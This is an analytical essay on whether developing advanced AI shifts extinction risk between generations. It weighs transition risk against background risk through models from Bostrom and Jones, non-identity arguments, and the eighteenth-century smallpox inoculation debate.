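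AI could produce such a mismatch. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger from artificial general intelligence depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that shape the balance between speed and safety. Leigh gives reasons to expect a poor balance. Because the benefits of preventing extinction spill across borders, each government can hope that others will pay. The benefits also reach future generations, who cannot vote or buy protection now. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that if an AI's values become fixed before people notice a growing risk, the necessary safety measures may never follow.

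Even a successful defence of the time of perils would both help and hurt the netting argument, which needs the background risk to fall with AI but stay high without it. If wealth and better policy would make the world safer anyway, AI has less risk left to remove. In the running example, if the background risk halved every hundred years without advanced AI, the curves would cross after about 190 years instead of 105. If it halved every seventy years, they would never cross, because the remaining background risk, added up over all future time, would come to slightly less than a 10% chance of extinction.

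### How AI may change the other dangers before it removes them

Even AI systems that are not superintelligent can affect the danger from engineered pandemics, the largest single item in the table of Ord's estimates. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh collects arguments that they could increase this danger. Language models give more people access to specialist knowledge, and biological design tools can help search for virus variants that infect cells more easily or escape immunity.

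Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. He concludes that would-be attackers have lacked ability more than motivation. The ability is becoming cheaper to acquire. In one experiment he mentions, researchers assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA in about six months for around $100,000.

This is evidence that AI could make biological attacks more common or more deadly. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, since an attack that killed a thousand times as many people as all 33 of those attacks together would still kill only nine thousand. States with trained staff and secret programmes may be the greater danger. Leigh also lists better cyber capabilities as one of AI's dangers. A cyberattack is unlikely to kill everyone by itself, though it could make a war or a pandemic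 harder to control.

The same advances can protect people. Better modelling helps vaccine designers as well as attackers, and faster sequencing can reveal an outbreak while it is still small. Leigh also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and building vaccine platforms that manufacturers can adapt quickly. None of these measures requires superintelligence. But he expects defence to lag because companies profit from more capable systems, while the benefits of safety go largely to others. That is a reason to expect the danger to come first, though it rests on incentives and not on measurements of what AI has done so far.

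The effect on the crossing time depends on which kind of AI provides the protection and whether people could have that protection without the riskier kind. Each row of the table shows the running example with one change.

| Change | Crossing time |
|---|---|
| None | about 105 years |
| The 10% transition risk is spread evenly over twenty years | about 105 years |
| AI's protection builds up steadily over thirty years | about 120 years |
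| Advanced AI doubles the background risk for ten years and then removes it | about 125 years |
| Less advanced AI halves the background risk, with or without advanced AI | about 210 years |

Early protection from less advanced AI doubles the crossing time, because it makes the world without advanced AI safer. A government that could have good pandemic detection without superintelligence would have less reason to accept the risk of superintelligence. Protection that comes only with advanced AI belongs instead on the curve for the world with advanced AI.

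Doubling the background risk for a decade delays the crossing in the table by only twenty years, but people alive at the start would bear most of the added risk. Their risk of extinction over those ten years would be 11.8% instead of 10%, compared with 1% if nobody developed advanced AI.

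## Deciding whether risk moves from one group of people to another

Advanced AI may not transfer risk from later generations to the present one, because the choice about AI also affects which people are born. It is hard to see how AI could lower the risk to someone who would never have existed without it. Calling this a risk transfer still seems natural, because the danger is front-loaded and most of the protection comes later.

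### A test for risk transfer

The idea comes from debates about regulation. Whipple argued in *Redistributing Risk* that a safety rule can reduce risk or simply move it, either to another technology or "from one risk bearer to another". Airbags did both. Wiener (1998) reports US government figures on airbags since their introduction in the 1980s in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

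A change transfers risk if it meets three conditions:

1. One group's risk goes up on balance.
2. A different group's risk goes down on balance.
3. The two effects come together, so that people cannot have the protection without the danger.

Driver-side airbags didn't move risk from one group to another, because drivers as a group ended up safer. Passenger-side airbags at first moved risk from adults to children, because they protected adults but killed children. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) describes two ways people later found to keep the protection without the danger: making children ride in the rear seat and designing airbags that adjust to the occupant.

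The words "on balance" matter because a change can remove risks as well as add them. The legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, complain that people who study the side effects of regulation usually count only the harmful ones. Someone could make the same mistake about AI. In the running example, a man with forty years left to live takes on a 10% transition risk but loses a 3.9% background risk, so his risk rises by about six percentage points rather than ten.

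The direction of a transfer also depends on the starting point. Developing AI moves risk towards the living compared with a world that never develops it, while a permanent ban moves risk towards later generations compared with a world that is going to develop it. Both comparisons involve the same pair of survival curves, so deciding who is imposing on whom requires norms of fairness as well as the idea of a transfer.

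### Where AI fits among other risk trade-offs

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, give the best-known classification of such cases. In their terms, the target risk is the danger that a policy is meant to reduce, and the countervailing risk is the danger that the policy creates. They ask whether the two risks involve the same type of harm and whether they endanger the same people. The table shows the four possible combinations, with examples that Rascoff and Revesz discuss.

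| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same type of harm** | Risk offset: consumers give up one sweetener that may cause cancer and switch to another | Risk transfer: recycling lead batteries exposes smelter workers and their neighbours to lead |
| **Different type of harm** | Risk substitution: less chlorine in drinking water means less cancer but more infectious disease | Risk transformation: fuel-economy rules reduce pollution but make cars less safe in a crash |

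With AI, the target risk is extinction from pandemics, war and other dangers, and the countervailing risk is extinction from AI itself. Although the causes differ, Graham and Wiener classify harms by their outcome, so both risks count as the same type and AI belongs in the top row. If AI instead left people alive but permanently powerless, it would belong in the bottom row.

It is harder to decide whether the risk stays within one population or moves to another. If the population in danger is humanity, AI is a risk offset, like an airbag that sometimes kills the driver it is meant to protect. If each generation is a separate population, AI looks more like the battery smelter, which moves risk from one group to another. Rascoff and Revesz note a similar difficulty with fuel economy, because many of the people who breathe exhaust fumes also ride in cars. Likewise, people alive today face the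 transition risk and also receive some of the protection.

The table has no separate category for timing. In his 2020 essay, Wiener lists timing and population as separate ways risks can differ, and he warns that precautions against existential risks may involve "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs". If a danger is moved by ten years, mostly the same people face it, but if it is moved by 150 years, entirely different people do.

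### What each group gains and loses

The crossing time, about 105 years in the running example, gives a way to divide people into three groups.

| Group | What they lose with AI | What they gain with AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | They face a 10% risk of extinction at once | They face no background risk afterwards, which would have been 3.9% over forty years |
| People born before the crossing | Humanity is less likely to last until their birth (90% instead of 95.1% for year 50) | They face no risk of extinction during their lives, instead of 7.7% over eighty years |
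| People born after the crossing | Nothing on balance | Humanity is more likely to last until their birth (90% instead of 86.1% for year 150), and they escape the same 7.7% risk |

If nobody lives past eighty, everyone alive now loses on balance, but who loses most depends on the measure. The risk of dying in an extinction rises by nine percentage points for someone with ten years left and by just over two for a newborn. But the newborn loses almost five expected years of life, while the older person loses only about one, because the newborn has more years to lose. Bostrom finds that the old have more reason than the young to want AI soon, but only because he counts the longer lives that AI might give them.

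The people born before the crossing don't all fare alike. As the survival curves showed, those born after about year 25 are more likely to exist and reach eighty with AI than without it. Expected years of life, however, are higher with AI only for births after about year 66. With AI, each birth that would take place if humanity survived has a 90% chance of happening and leads to eighty years of life, for an average of 72 years. Without AI, the average is about 77 years for a birth in year 0 and falls for later births because humanity is less likely to last until then.

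All these boundaries treat a lower chance of being born as a loss. If it is instead neither a gain nor a loss, everyone born after the transition benefits, including a girl born in year 1, who escapes the background risk and has no transition to live through. Only the living would lose. But a supporter of AI who ignores the transition's effect on whether later people exist must also ignore the much better chance of existing that AI gives people in year 500.

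### Why later people may be different people

"The girl born in year 50" would almost certainly be a different person in each world, although the comparison so far has treated her as the same one. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the reason famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A child grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split-second delay would probably have been enough.

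Large social changes alter when children are conceived everywhere, and therefore who is born. Parfit asked how many of his readers could claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Advanced AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Within a few years, most newborns in the world with AI would be different people from those in the world without it. After a century or two, the two worlds might have no people in common.

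Parfit's best-known example of the non-identity problem is a community that can either conserve its natural resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse after that. The people who live in the worse period would not have existed under conservation, because different couples would have had different children. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off, yet it seems plainly wrong.

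It is hard to find a beneficiary in the AI case, just as it is hard to find a victim in the depletion case. Suppose the transition succeeds and a woman born in year 150 lives free of extinction risk. If nobody had developed AI, she would not have existed, and somebody else would have faced a 7.7% risk. But the transition risk fell on people who were already alive and would have been alive with or without AI.

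So the important boundary for identity comes almost immediately, long before the crossing time. The condition that a different group's risk goes down is easy to check for the adults whom airbags protect. For people not yet conceived, it depends on what it means to lower "their" risk. Philosophers answer this in several ways, which lead to different conclusions about whether AI transfers any risk.

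### A burden with no recipient

A person-affecting view, which counts only effects on particular people, implies that the living bear a burden that benefits nobody. AI raises a forty-year-old's risk from 3.9% to 10%. Later people, such as those born in year 150, are safe, but AI has not made any of them safer than they would otherwise have been.

This view is attractive because every complaint it recognises belongs to a particular person. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed it by saying that people favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A couple who decide not to have children do not wrong the children they might have had. If so, present people who refuse a dangerous technology do not wrong the safer people who would have lived after it, and they need not risk their own lives to bring those people into existence.

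But the same reasoning excuses too much. Suppose a government buries a pathogen in containers that will start to leak in two hundred years, and building the storage site changes who is born. The leak eventually kills many people, but all of them had lives worth living and would not have existed without the decision. If an act is wrong only when it makes someone worse off, the government did nothing wrong. Most people would reject that conclusion, much as they reject the one about depletion.

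Some philosophers reply that an act can harm people without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On their account, the leaking pathogen harms its victims even though they would not exist without it. This gives people a reason to leave a safe world to later generations, but it does not identify anyone who benefits from a transfer of risk, because the people in the safe world are not the people harmed in the dangerous one.

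Another reply is that, before anyone decides about AI, each possible person has a minute chance of being born on either path. If that chance is about the same on both, apart from the chance that humanity lasts long enough, the two paths can be compared from her point of view. Suppose her chance of being born in year 50 would be one in a trillion if humanity were certain to survive until then. Her chance is 90% of that with AI and about 95% without it, but AI also removes the danger during her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such arguments work for some non-identity cases and not for others. They also require people to take seriously the interests of someone with a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, which Narveson would presumably refuse to do.

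### A better or worse total

An impersonal view counts future lives regardless of who lives them. On this view, depletion in Parfit's case is worse than conservation in one respect, because it makes life two centuries from now worse, even though it harms no particular person. Likewise, a 90% chance that humanity exists in year 500 is better than a 61% chance, even though the people alive then would be different.

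This makes the non-identity problem harmless, but it also leaves little reason to talk about transfers. A supporter of the total theory, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, can agree that AI puts the living in more danger. But she judges the outcome by adding their losses to everyone else's gains, whether or not the losses and gains fall on the same people.

Many people find that indifference hard to accept. Suppose AI leaves a residual risk of 0.02% a year. If the population is constant and every year of life counts equally, the total favours developing AI at any transition risk below 80%. A man with forty years left could then face an almost 80% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, instead of a 3.9% chance of dying in some other catastrophe, largely for the sake of people thousands of years away. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman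 and Thornley similarly write that one prominent argument from the value of the far future would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and that democratic governments therefore cannot use it to guide policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes without that argument.

The total theory also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any large population whose lives are all very good, the theory implies that some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Some philosophers accept this conclusion or argue that every credible theory has a similar one. Others hold a mixed view, in which future lives count but harm to particular people counts separately. The burden on the living is then again a reason against AI, although total wellbeing is a reason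 for it.

### Generations as offices

People often speak of groups and positions that stay the same while their members change. If a town votes to raise its fire chief's salary starting next year, the fire chief will be better off, whoever that turns out to be. A grandmother can set up a trust for her grandchildren before any of them is born. "The people born in year 150" may be a group of this kind. Different people would be born that year on the two paths, but the group's risk would be 7.7% on one path and zero on the other.

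If generations count as offices in this sense, AI can transfer risk by making the present generation's office more dangerous and later ones safer. This idea has some support in the literature on the non-identity problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a few philosophers suspect that the problem depends on overly strict assumptions about what it takes to make "a person" worse off, which rule out natural descriptions of the cases. Treating a whole generation as an office extends their suggestion considerably.

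However, an office can improve without anyone benefiting. Suppose a school dismisses a caretaker with asthma and hires one without it. In a sense, the caretaker's health has improved, but nobody is healthier. If risk matters because it may kill people, a lower risk for an office matters only because of the people who hold it, so we still have to ask whether any of them is better off.

The choice of groups also seems arbitrary. A family, a nation and humanity all continue while their members change. If humanity is the group, the same group takes the early risk and enjoys the later protection, which makes AI an offset. The same is true of a family line whose members all pass through the transition and share in what follows. AI counts as a transfer only if the groups are generations, and calling it one requires a reason to divide people that way. One reason is that the living will go through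 the transition but can't receive the benefits that go to their descendants.

### Who loses if humanity dies out early

Early extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so later people might seem to have the most at stake. On this argument, they are not free riders who benefit from a danger that only earlier people faced.

The argument depends on a distinction between when a catastrophe happens and whose loss it is. A woman who dies at thirty loses her fifties, which would have begun twenty years later. The loss is hers because she would have lived through those years. If everyone dies in year 0, the years people would have lived around year 150 are missing too, but they don't belong to anyone who ever existed.

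If lost years of life count no matter who would have lived them, people alive today bear only a small share of the loss from an AI catastrophe. In the running example, humanity can expect to last another 1,000 years without AI. Suppose the population is constant and people alive today have forty years left on average. An AI catastrophe in year 0 would then destroy about 1,000 expected years of human life for each person alive. Only about forty of those years, or 4%, would be that person's own, and people not yet born would have lived the rest.

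On a person-affecting view, the living bear the whole loss, because nobody else exists to lose anything. This view makes the early risk look most like a burden on one generation, but it also leaves no second group for risk to move to or from. If generations are offices, meaning positions that different people could fill, some of the loss falls on later offices, because they would be left empty. Counting an empty office as a victim is strange, but anyone who says that AI makes later offices safer should also count it as a loss to them if a failed transition leaves them empty.

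Risk can move from one group to another even if future people bear most of the loss from extinction. The test is how each group's overall prospects change. With AI, a person due to be born in year 150 has a 90% chance of existing and reaching eighty, compared with 79.5% without it. The 90% already accounts for the possibility that the transition fails and she is never born. Her prospects therefore improve even after counting her full share of the early risk, while the prospects of people alive today get worse. Future people's share of the loss disproves only the claim that they become safer without bearing any of the risk.

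### When "intergenerational transfer of risk" is accurate

AI moves risk from later people to living people if four conditions hold. It must raise the risk that living people face over the rest of their own lives. It must improve later people's prospects, even after allowing for the chance that a failed transition prevents their birth. It must be impossible to get the protection without the danger. And the later group must in some sense be the same on both paths, for example because a generation counts as an office that different people could fill. The last condition is philosophical, and the others depend on the numbers. The table applies them to the running example and three variations, measuring people's prospects by their chance of living to eighty.

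| Case | People alive now | People born later | Accurate description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | All lose | Those born after about year 25 gain | Transfer between generations, if the later group is the same on both paths |
| The residual risk equals the background risk | All lose | All lose | Added danger, with no transfer |
| Less advanced AI already gives the same protection | All lose | All lose | Added danger, with no transfer |
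| The transition risk is 2% | Those with less than about 20 years left lose, and the rest gain | All gain | Transfer from younger to older people, many of them alive now |

Anyone who rejects the philosophical condition can still describe the running example accurately. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can say that AI puts a burden on the living, and someone who holds the total theory can say that it improves humanity's long-term prospects while increasing the danger at the start.

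With a transition risk of 2%, some of the transfer is between people who exist whatever anyone decides about AI. A seventy-five-year-old woman with five years left would face a 2% risk of extinction instead of 0.5%, while her ten-year-old grandson, with seventy years left, would face 2% instead of 6.8%.

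## Counting what people alive today stand to gain

In the running example, people alive today lose from advanced AI because it gives them nothing except protection from extinction. The example assumes that nobody lives past eighty, with or without AI. But an AI that could end pandemics might also cure cancer or slow ageing, and some of the people who took the risk would live to benefit from the cures. Much of the benefit would then come sooner, although the protection from extinction would still be back-loaded.

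A fairly small medical gain would offset the AI risk for people alive today. Without AI, a forty-year-old who would otherwise live to eighty can expect 39.2 more years rather than forty, because of the background risk. With AI, she has a 90% chance of surviving the transition. Her life expectancy is the same with or without AI if successful AI gives her 43.6 more years instead of forty, a gain of 3.6 years. A newborn would need a gain of about 5.4 years, and a seventy-year-old about 1.1.

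### Where the 97% threshold comes from

Bostrom makes this comparison with a much larger medical gain. In his simplest model, people choose between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has forty years left. If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation treatments give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and keep it there. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

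(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever p is below about 97%.

The general formula uses yearly death rates. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause without superintelligence and m₁ the same chance after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so forty years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5%. The table applies the formula to four kinds of success.

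| What success brings | Highest risk that does not lower life expectancy |
|---|---|
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% |
| Twenty extra years | 33% |
| Twenty extra years, with life twice as good | 67% |
| Only an end to the background risk of 0.1% a year | 4% |

In the last row, AI removes the danger of extinction but leaves disease and ageing as they are, so the yearly death rate falls only from 2.5% to 2.4%. The netting argument counts only this benefit, which justifies a transition risk of just 4% for the average living person. Anyone who accepts a 10% risk purely for her own sake must also be expecting medical benefits from AI.

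The figure of 1,400 years is an assumption, which Bostrom calls conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people. Nobody has shown that treatments to extend life this far are possible. Doubt about them lowers the threshold less than one might expect, because even a small chance of such a long life adds many years to life expectancy. If a successful launch has only a 1 in 10 chance of bringing lives of 1,400 years, and lifespans otherwise stay the same, the threshold is still 77%. At 1 in 100 it is 25%.

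Many people would not value those years so highly. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He therefore also considers people for whom each extra year adds less value than the one before. To measure how quickly the value falls, he uses a number from health economics, 0.26, where zero would mean that every year counts the same. In the simplest model, with each lifespan treated as certain, this lowers the threshold from 97% to about 93% for a life of 1,400 years, and from 33% to about 26% for a gain of twenty years.

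Bostrom doesn't present the 97% as a recommendation, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His fuller models allow for discounting and for waiting while AI becomes safer, and in many cases a short delay turns out best. He also points out that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and that a badly designed pause could do harm.

### Why wealth justifies less risk than health

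In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published in a journal the following year, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts with economic gains rather than medical ones. He imagines a society that can use a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure.

Another year of using the AI is worthwhile for society as long as a 10% rise in consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything, which is true until a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and consumption per person at around $40,000, a ratio of about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more.

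How soon that happens depends on γ, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, which economists call log utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to her of one more dollar. The same doubling cuts that value to a quarter when γ is 2 and to an eighth when γ is 3.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
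|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The risk accepted drops so sharply because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is greater than 1. With Jones's numbers and a γ of 2, even unlimited wealth could make a year of life only about a sixth better than the average American's today, so a large risk of death is hard to justify. Log utility has no such ceiling, but its answer depends heavily on the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all under any of the three values of γ.

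Poor people have more to gain from growth, so they should accept more risk. Suppose γ is 2 and someone who consumes half as much as the average American would see her consumption grow at the same 10%. At a yearly risk of 1%, she should want the AI to run for about eleven years and accept a total risk of about 11%. At a yearly risk of 2%, she should still accept a total risk of about 10%, while the average American should accept none.

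The acceptable risk is much higher if AI improves health as well as growth. Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the start, like the transition risk in the running example. Growth is 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. If AI does nothing for health, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%.

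Jones explains that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". A lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, whereas extra income adds less and less to welfare as people get richer. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption raises the limit on acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. So a 10% transition risk would be too high in exchange for any amount of wealth but acceptable in exchange for a halved death rate. The second model also counts people born later and discounts future welfare, so these limits don't reflect only the interests of people alive today.

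People alive today could benefit from both economic growth and longer lives, but only longer lives could justify a large risk to them. The claim that AI's benefits come late is mostly true if AI brings little more than wealth and protection from rare catastrophes, but false if life-extending treatments arrive soon and reach most people.

### Old people against young people

Forty years is an average, and a risk that suits the average person may not suit someone older or younger. If success would give everyone twenty more years, someone with L years left breaks even at a risk of 20 / (L + 20). The table leaves out background risk and includes a case where the treatment takes ten years to arrive.

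| Years left without AI | Highest acceptable risk if treatment comes at once | Highest acceptable risk if it comes after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 0% |
| 40 | 33% | 33% |
| 70 | 22% | 22% |

If the treatment comes at once, a woman with eight years left risks those eight years to gain twenty more, while her grandson risks seventy to gain the same twenty. Both gain at a transition risk of 10%, but at 40% she gains and he loses. Bostrom finds the same conflict and adds that sick or poor people also generally have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon.

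A ten-year delay reverses the conflict. The grandmother dies before the treatment reaches her, so she should refuse any risk, while her grandson can still accept a 22% risk. The delay is plausible. Bostrom himself notes, when discussing systems just short of superintelligence, that many new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. Superintelligence might shorten this process, but the old have the strongest reason to want AI early only if it does.

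If success brings 1,400 years instead of twenty more, the disagreement almost disappears. Someone with seventy years left should accept a risk of up to 95%, and someone with eight years left up to 99%, because both stand to gain so much that the years they already have left hardly matter.

People also care about each other. The grandmother may oppose a gamble that is good for her if it would endanger her grandson, and he may support one that is bad for him if it might save her. Bostrom guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out among people now alive.

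### Whether the worse off should count for more

A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. This can change the verdict even when everyone's gains and losses stay the same. If the transition risk is 40% and the treatment adds twenty years of life, the grandmother gains 8.8 expected years and her grandson loses 16, a net loss of 7.2 years. If each of her years counts double because she is worse off, her gain counts as 17.6 years and outweighs his loss.

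Bostrom thinks such weighting generally favours an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and the sick and the old are less able to wait. He considers whether poor countries are an exception, since their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than twenty-five years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, but people in poor countries still have fewer left.

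It is less obvious that the grandmother is worse off than her grandson. She has fewer years left, but she has already lived to an age he might never reach. Bostrom tests the idea that years already lived should count against someone by imagining two people, aged ten and twenty, who will both die at thirty of a genetic disease. A single dose of a drug would let one of them live to fifty. Bostrom finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim merely for being younger. It seems better to compare their whole lifespans, which are equal.

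The main rival is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond seventy adds little. It would favour the young and a later launch. He replies that old age seems worth little now because it so often brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it provides little evidence on whether they would value a five-hundredth year as much as an eighty-first.

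All of this assumes that the worse off get the treatment. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would receive more of the benefits from AI. If a poor farmer couldn't afford the treatment, he would face the same risk of extinction as a rich man but would not gain the extra years. Giving his interests more weight would then count against the launch.

### A precedent from the eighteenth century

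In the eighteenth century, people faced a similar choice about smallpox. Doctors could put material from a patient's smallpox pustules into a healthy person's skin, a procedure called inoculation. According to *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (Gosztonyi, 2021), inoculation usually caused a milder illness and gave lifelong immunity, but it sometimes killed. A parent had to weigh a small immediate danger from inoculation against a larger danger from smallpox spread over the years to come.

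The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that eliminating smallpox would raise life expectancy at birth by about three years, from roughly 26.5 to between 29.5 and 30. He assumed that anyone who had not yet had the disease had a 1 in 8 chance of catching it each year, and that those who caught it had a 1 in 8 chance of dying from it (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002, *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*).

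Inoculation killed about 1 person in 200, according to an estimate from the time reported in Tröhler (2020), *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies*. That risk reduces the gain in life expectancy by less than two months. By the reasoning of the go/no-go model, inoculation would have raised life expectancy as long as it killed fewer than about 1 person in 10. Bernoulli thought the case for inoculation was clear, and that it was also in the interest of the state.

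The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert attacked this argument at the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1760. He objected that a person who chooses inoculation risks death within the month, while the extra years come at the end of life. In *On the Duration of Life* (1768), he added that those years should count for less because they might come after sixty, when a person is already infirm. He thought the danger should count for more because it was immediate, but admitted he could only guess how large either correction should be.

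D'Alembert also described a lottery in which half the players die at once and the other half live for a hundred years, or even a thousand. If the survivors lived a thousand years, the average player would live five hundred, yet he doubted that anybody would enter. In ordinary life the risk of dying is spread over a long time and is slight in any short period, whereas the lottery concentrates it in a moment. He complained that the people who do the calculations ignore this difference, though everyone else takes it into account.

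The thousand-year lottery closely resembles Bostrom's go/no-go model with a 50% transition risk. Bostrom assumes that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before, which partly answers d'Alembert, but only weakly when the diminishing-returns parameter is 0.26, the value he uses from health economics. For someone with forty years left to refuse the lottery for that reason alone, the parameter would have to be about 0.8, three times as large. Either d'Alembert was wrong about what people would choose, or people care much less about very long lives than a value of 0.26 implies.

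D'Alembert's point about old age does not fit smallpox very well, because much of the benefit of inoculation went to the young. As Gosztonyi remarks, he seems to have overlooked that the three-year gain is an average. Most inoculated people would have lived just as long without it, while a child whom it saved from smallpox might gain fifty years, starting at once. Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that half of all people died by age 11.5, and that without smallpox half would have lived to 25.5.

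His objection fits life extension better. If AI gives a thirty-year-old twenty extra years, she will live them after eighty, but the transition endangers the fifty years before that. Rejuvenation might make her later years as healthy as her earlier ones, which would answer his point about infirmity, but she would still wait fifty years for the extra twenty.

D'Alembert still supported inoculation. Gosztonyi explains that d'Alembert rejected the idea that a calculation could settle the matter, partly because a government and a family face different decisions. A government can look at the average, but a father whose son dies of inoculation gets no comfort from it and knows that he chose the procedure.

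### When the living gamble with their descendants' existence

An inoculation that went wrong killed one patient while other families carried on, but if AI goes wrong in the way these models assume, nobody will have descendants. The longer AI might let people alive today live, the more danger they have reason to accept, and the greater the risk that later people never exist.

Suppose the transition risk is 25%, and a successful AI ends the background risk of 0.1% a year and provides treatments that let everyone live to a hundred instead of eighty. Without advanced AI, ordinary medical research would find the same treatments in a hundred years, too late for almost everyone now alive. But anyone born after about year 20 would be under eighty when the treatments arrived, and so would live to a hundred even without advanced AI. The table counts zero years for a person who is never born.

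| Person | Expected years without AI | Expected years with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alive now, with 8 years left | 8 | 21 |
| Alive now, with 40 years left | 39 | 45 |
| Due to be born in year 50 | 91 | 75 |
| Due to be born in year 150 | 82 | 75 |
| Due to be born in year 300 | 71 | 75 |

Nearly everyone alive now gains, but small children lose slightly. People due to be born in the next 240 years or so lose, because they would have had the same treatments without AI, and AI makes them less likely to exist. This reverses the transfer in the running example, since people alive now improve their own prospects by putting the existence of the next several generations at risk. As before, this is a transfer only if generations count as offices.

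People due to be born after about year 240 still gain, because by then the accumulated background risk would exceed the risk from the transition. If AI brought the treatments but left the background risk unchanged, every later generation would lose, but a forty-year-old would gain about four years. The netting argument would then fail completely because AI would remove no existential risk, yet most living people would have a selfish reason to go ahead.

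The reversal depends on what medicine could achieve without advanced AI. If ordinary research never found the treatments, a person due to be born in year 50 could expect to live 73 years without AI and 75 with it, so she would gain slightly too. People alive today have the most selfish reason to hurry when ordinary research would find the treatments anyway, but too late for them.

### What critics say about counting only the living

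On Bostrom's person-affecting view, the last three rows of the table have no weight. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds that indefensible. In *Full speed ahead!*, he notes that Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He accepts that Bostrom is open about leaving them out here. But he thinks the restriction lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it as a mere calculation, and he fears that policymakers will take the case literally.

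Bostrom has answered similar criticism online by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible ethical outlook, so it is worth finding out what it implies. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. It also means that someone who cares about both her own life and her descendants can't take the 97% as her answer, because it includes only her concern for her own life.

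A second objection is that living people care about the future. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to a thousand. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but a model that counts only a person's own years would leave out such a preference. Bostrom has replied to other critics that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might exist centuries from now. Those budgets suggest that people care less about distant generations, but they don't show that people would be indifferent to human extinction as long as they had lived well themselves.

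Some readers have also objected that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the survivors. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet it is better in one way, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that there may be reasons to regard killing a random part of the population differently from allowing a technology to develop. Jones acknowledges that his own models have the same limitation. They treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and he says that people who think extinction is worse might want lower limits than his.

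The go/no-go model also assumes that the worst outcome is a quick death. Critics point out that a failed transition might instead leave people alive under the permanent control of a hostile AI or a cruel ruler. If some failures were worse than death, the tolerable risk would be lower even for someone who cared only about herself.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A father in 1760 who distrusted Bernoulli's arithmetic could refuse to have his son inoculated, but no parent could keep a child out of the transition to advanced AI.

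## Choosing a discount rate and seeing what it decides

D'Alembert thought that distant years of life should count for less than near ones, but he could only guess how much less. Economists use a discount rate, the percentage of value a benefit loses for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in a century counts for about 5% of the same benefit today. The netting argument is very sensitive to this rate because AI does not come out ahead for 105 years in the running example.

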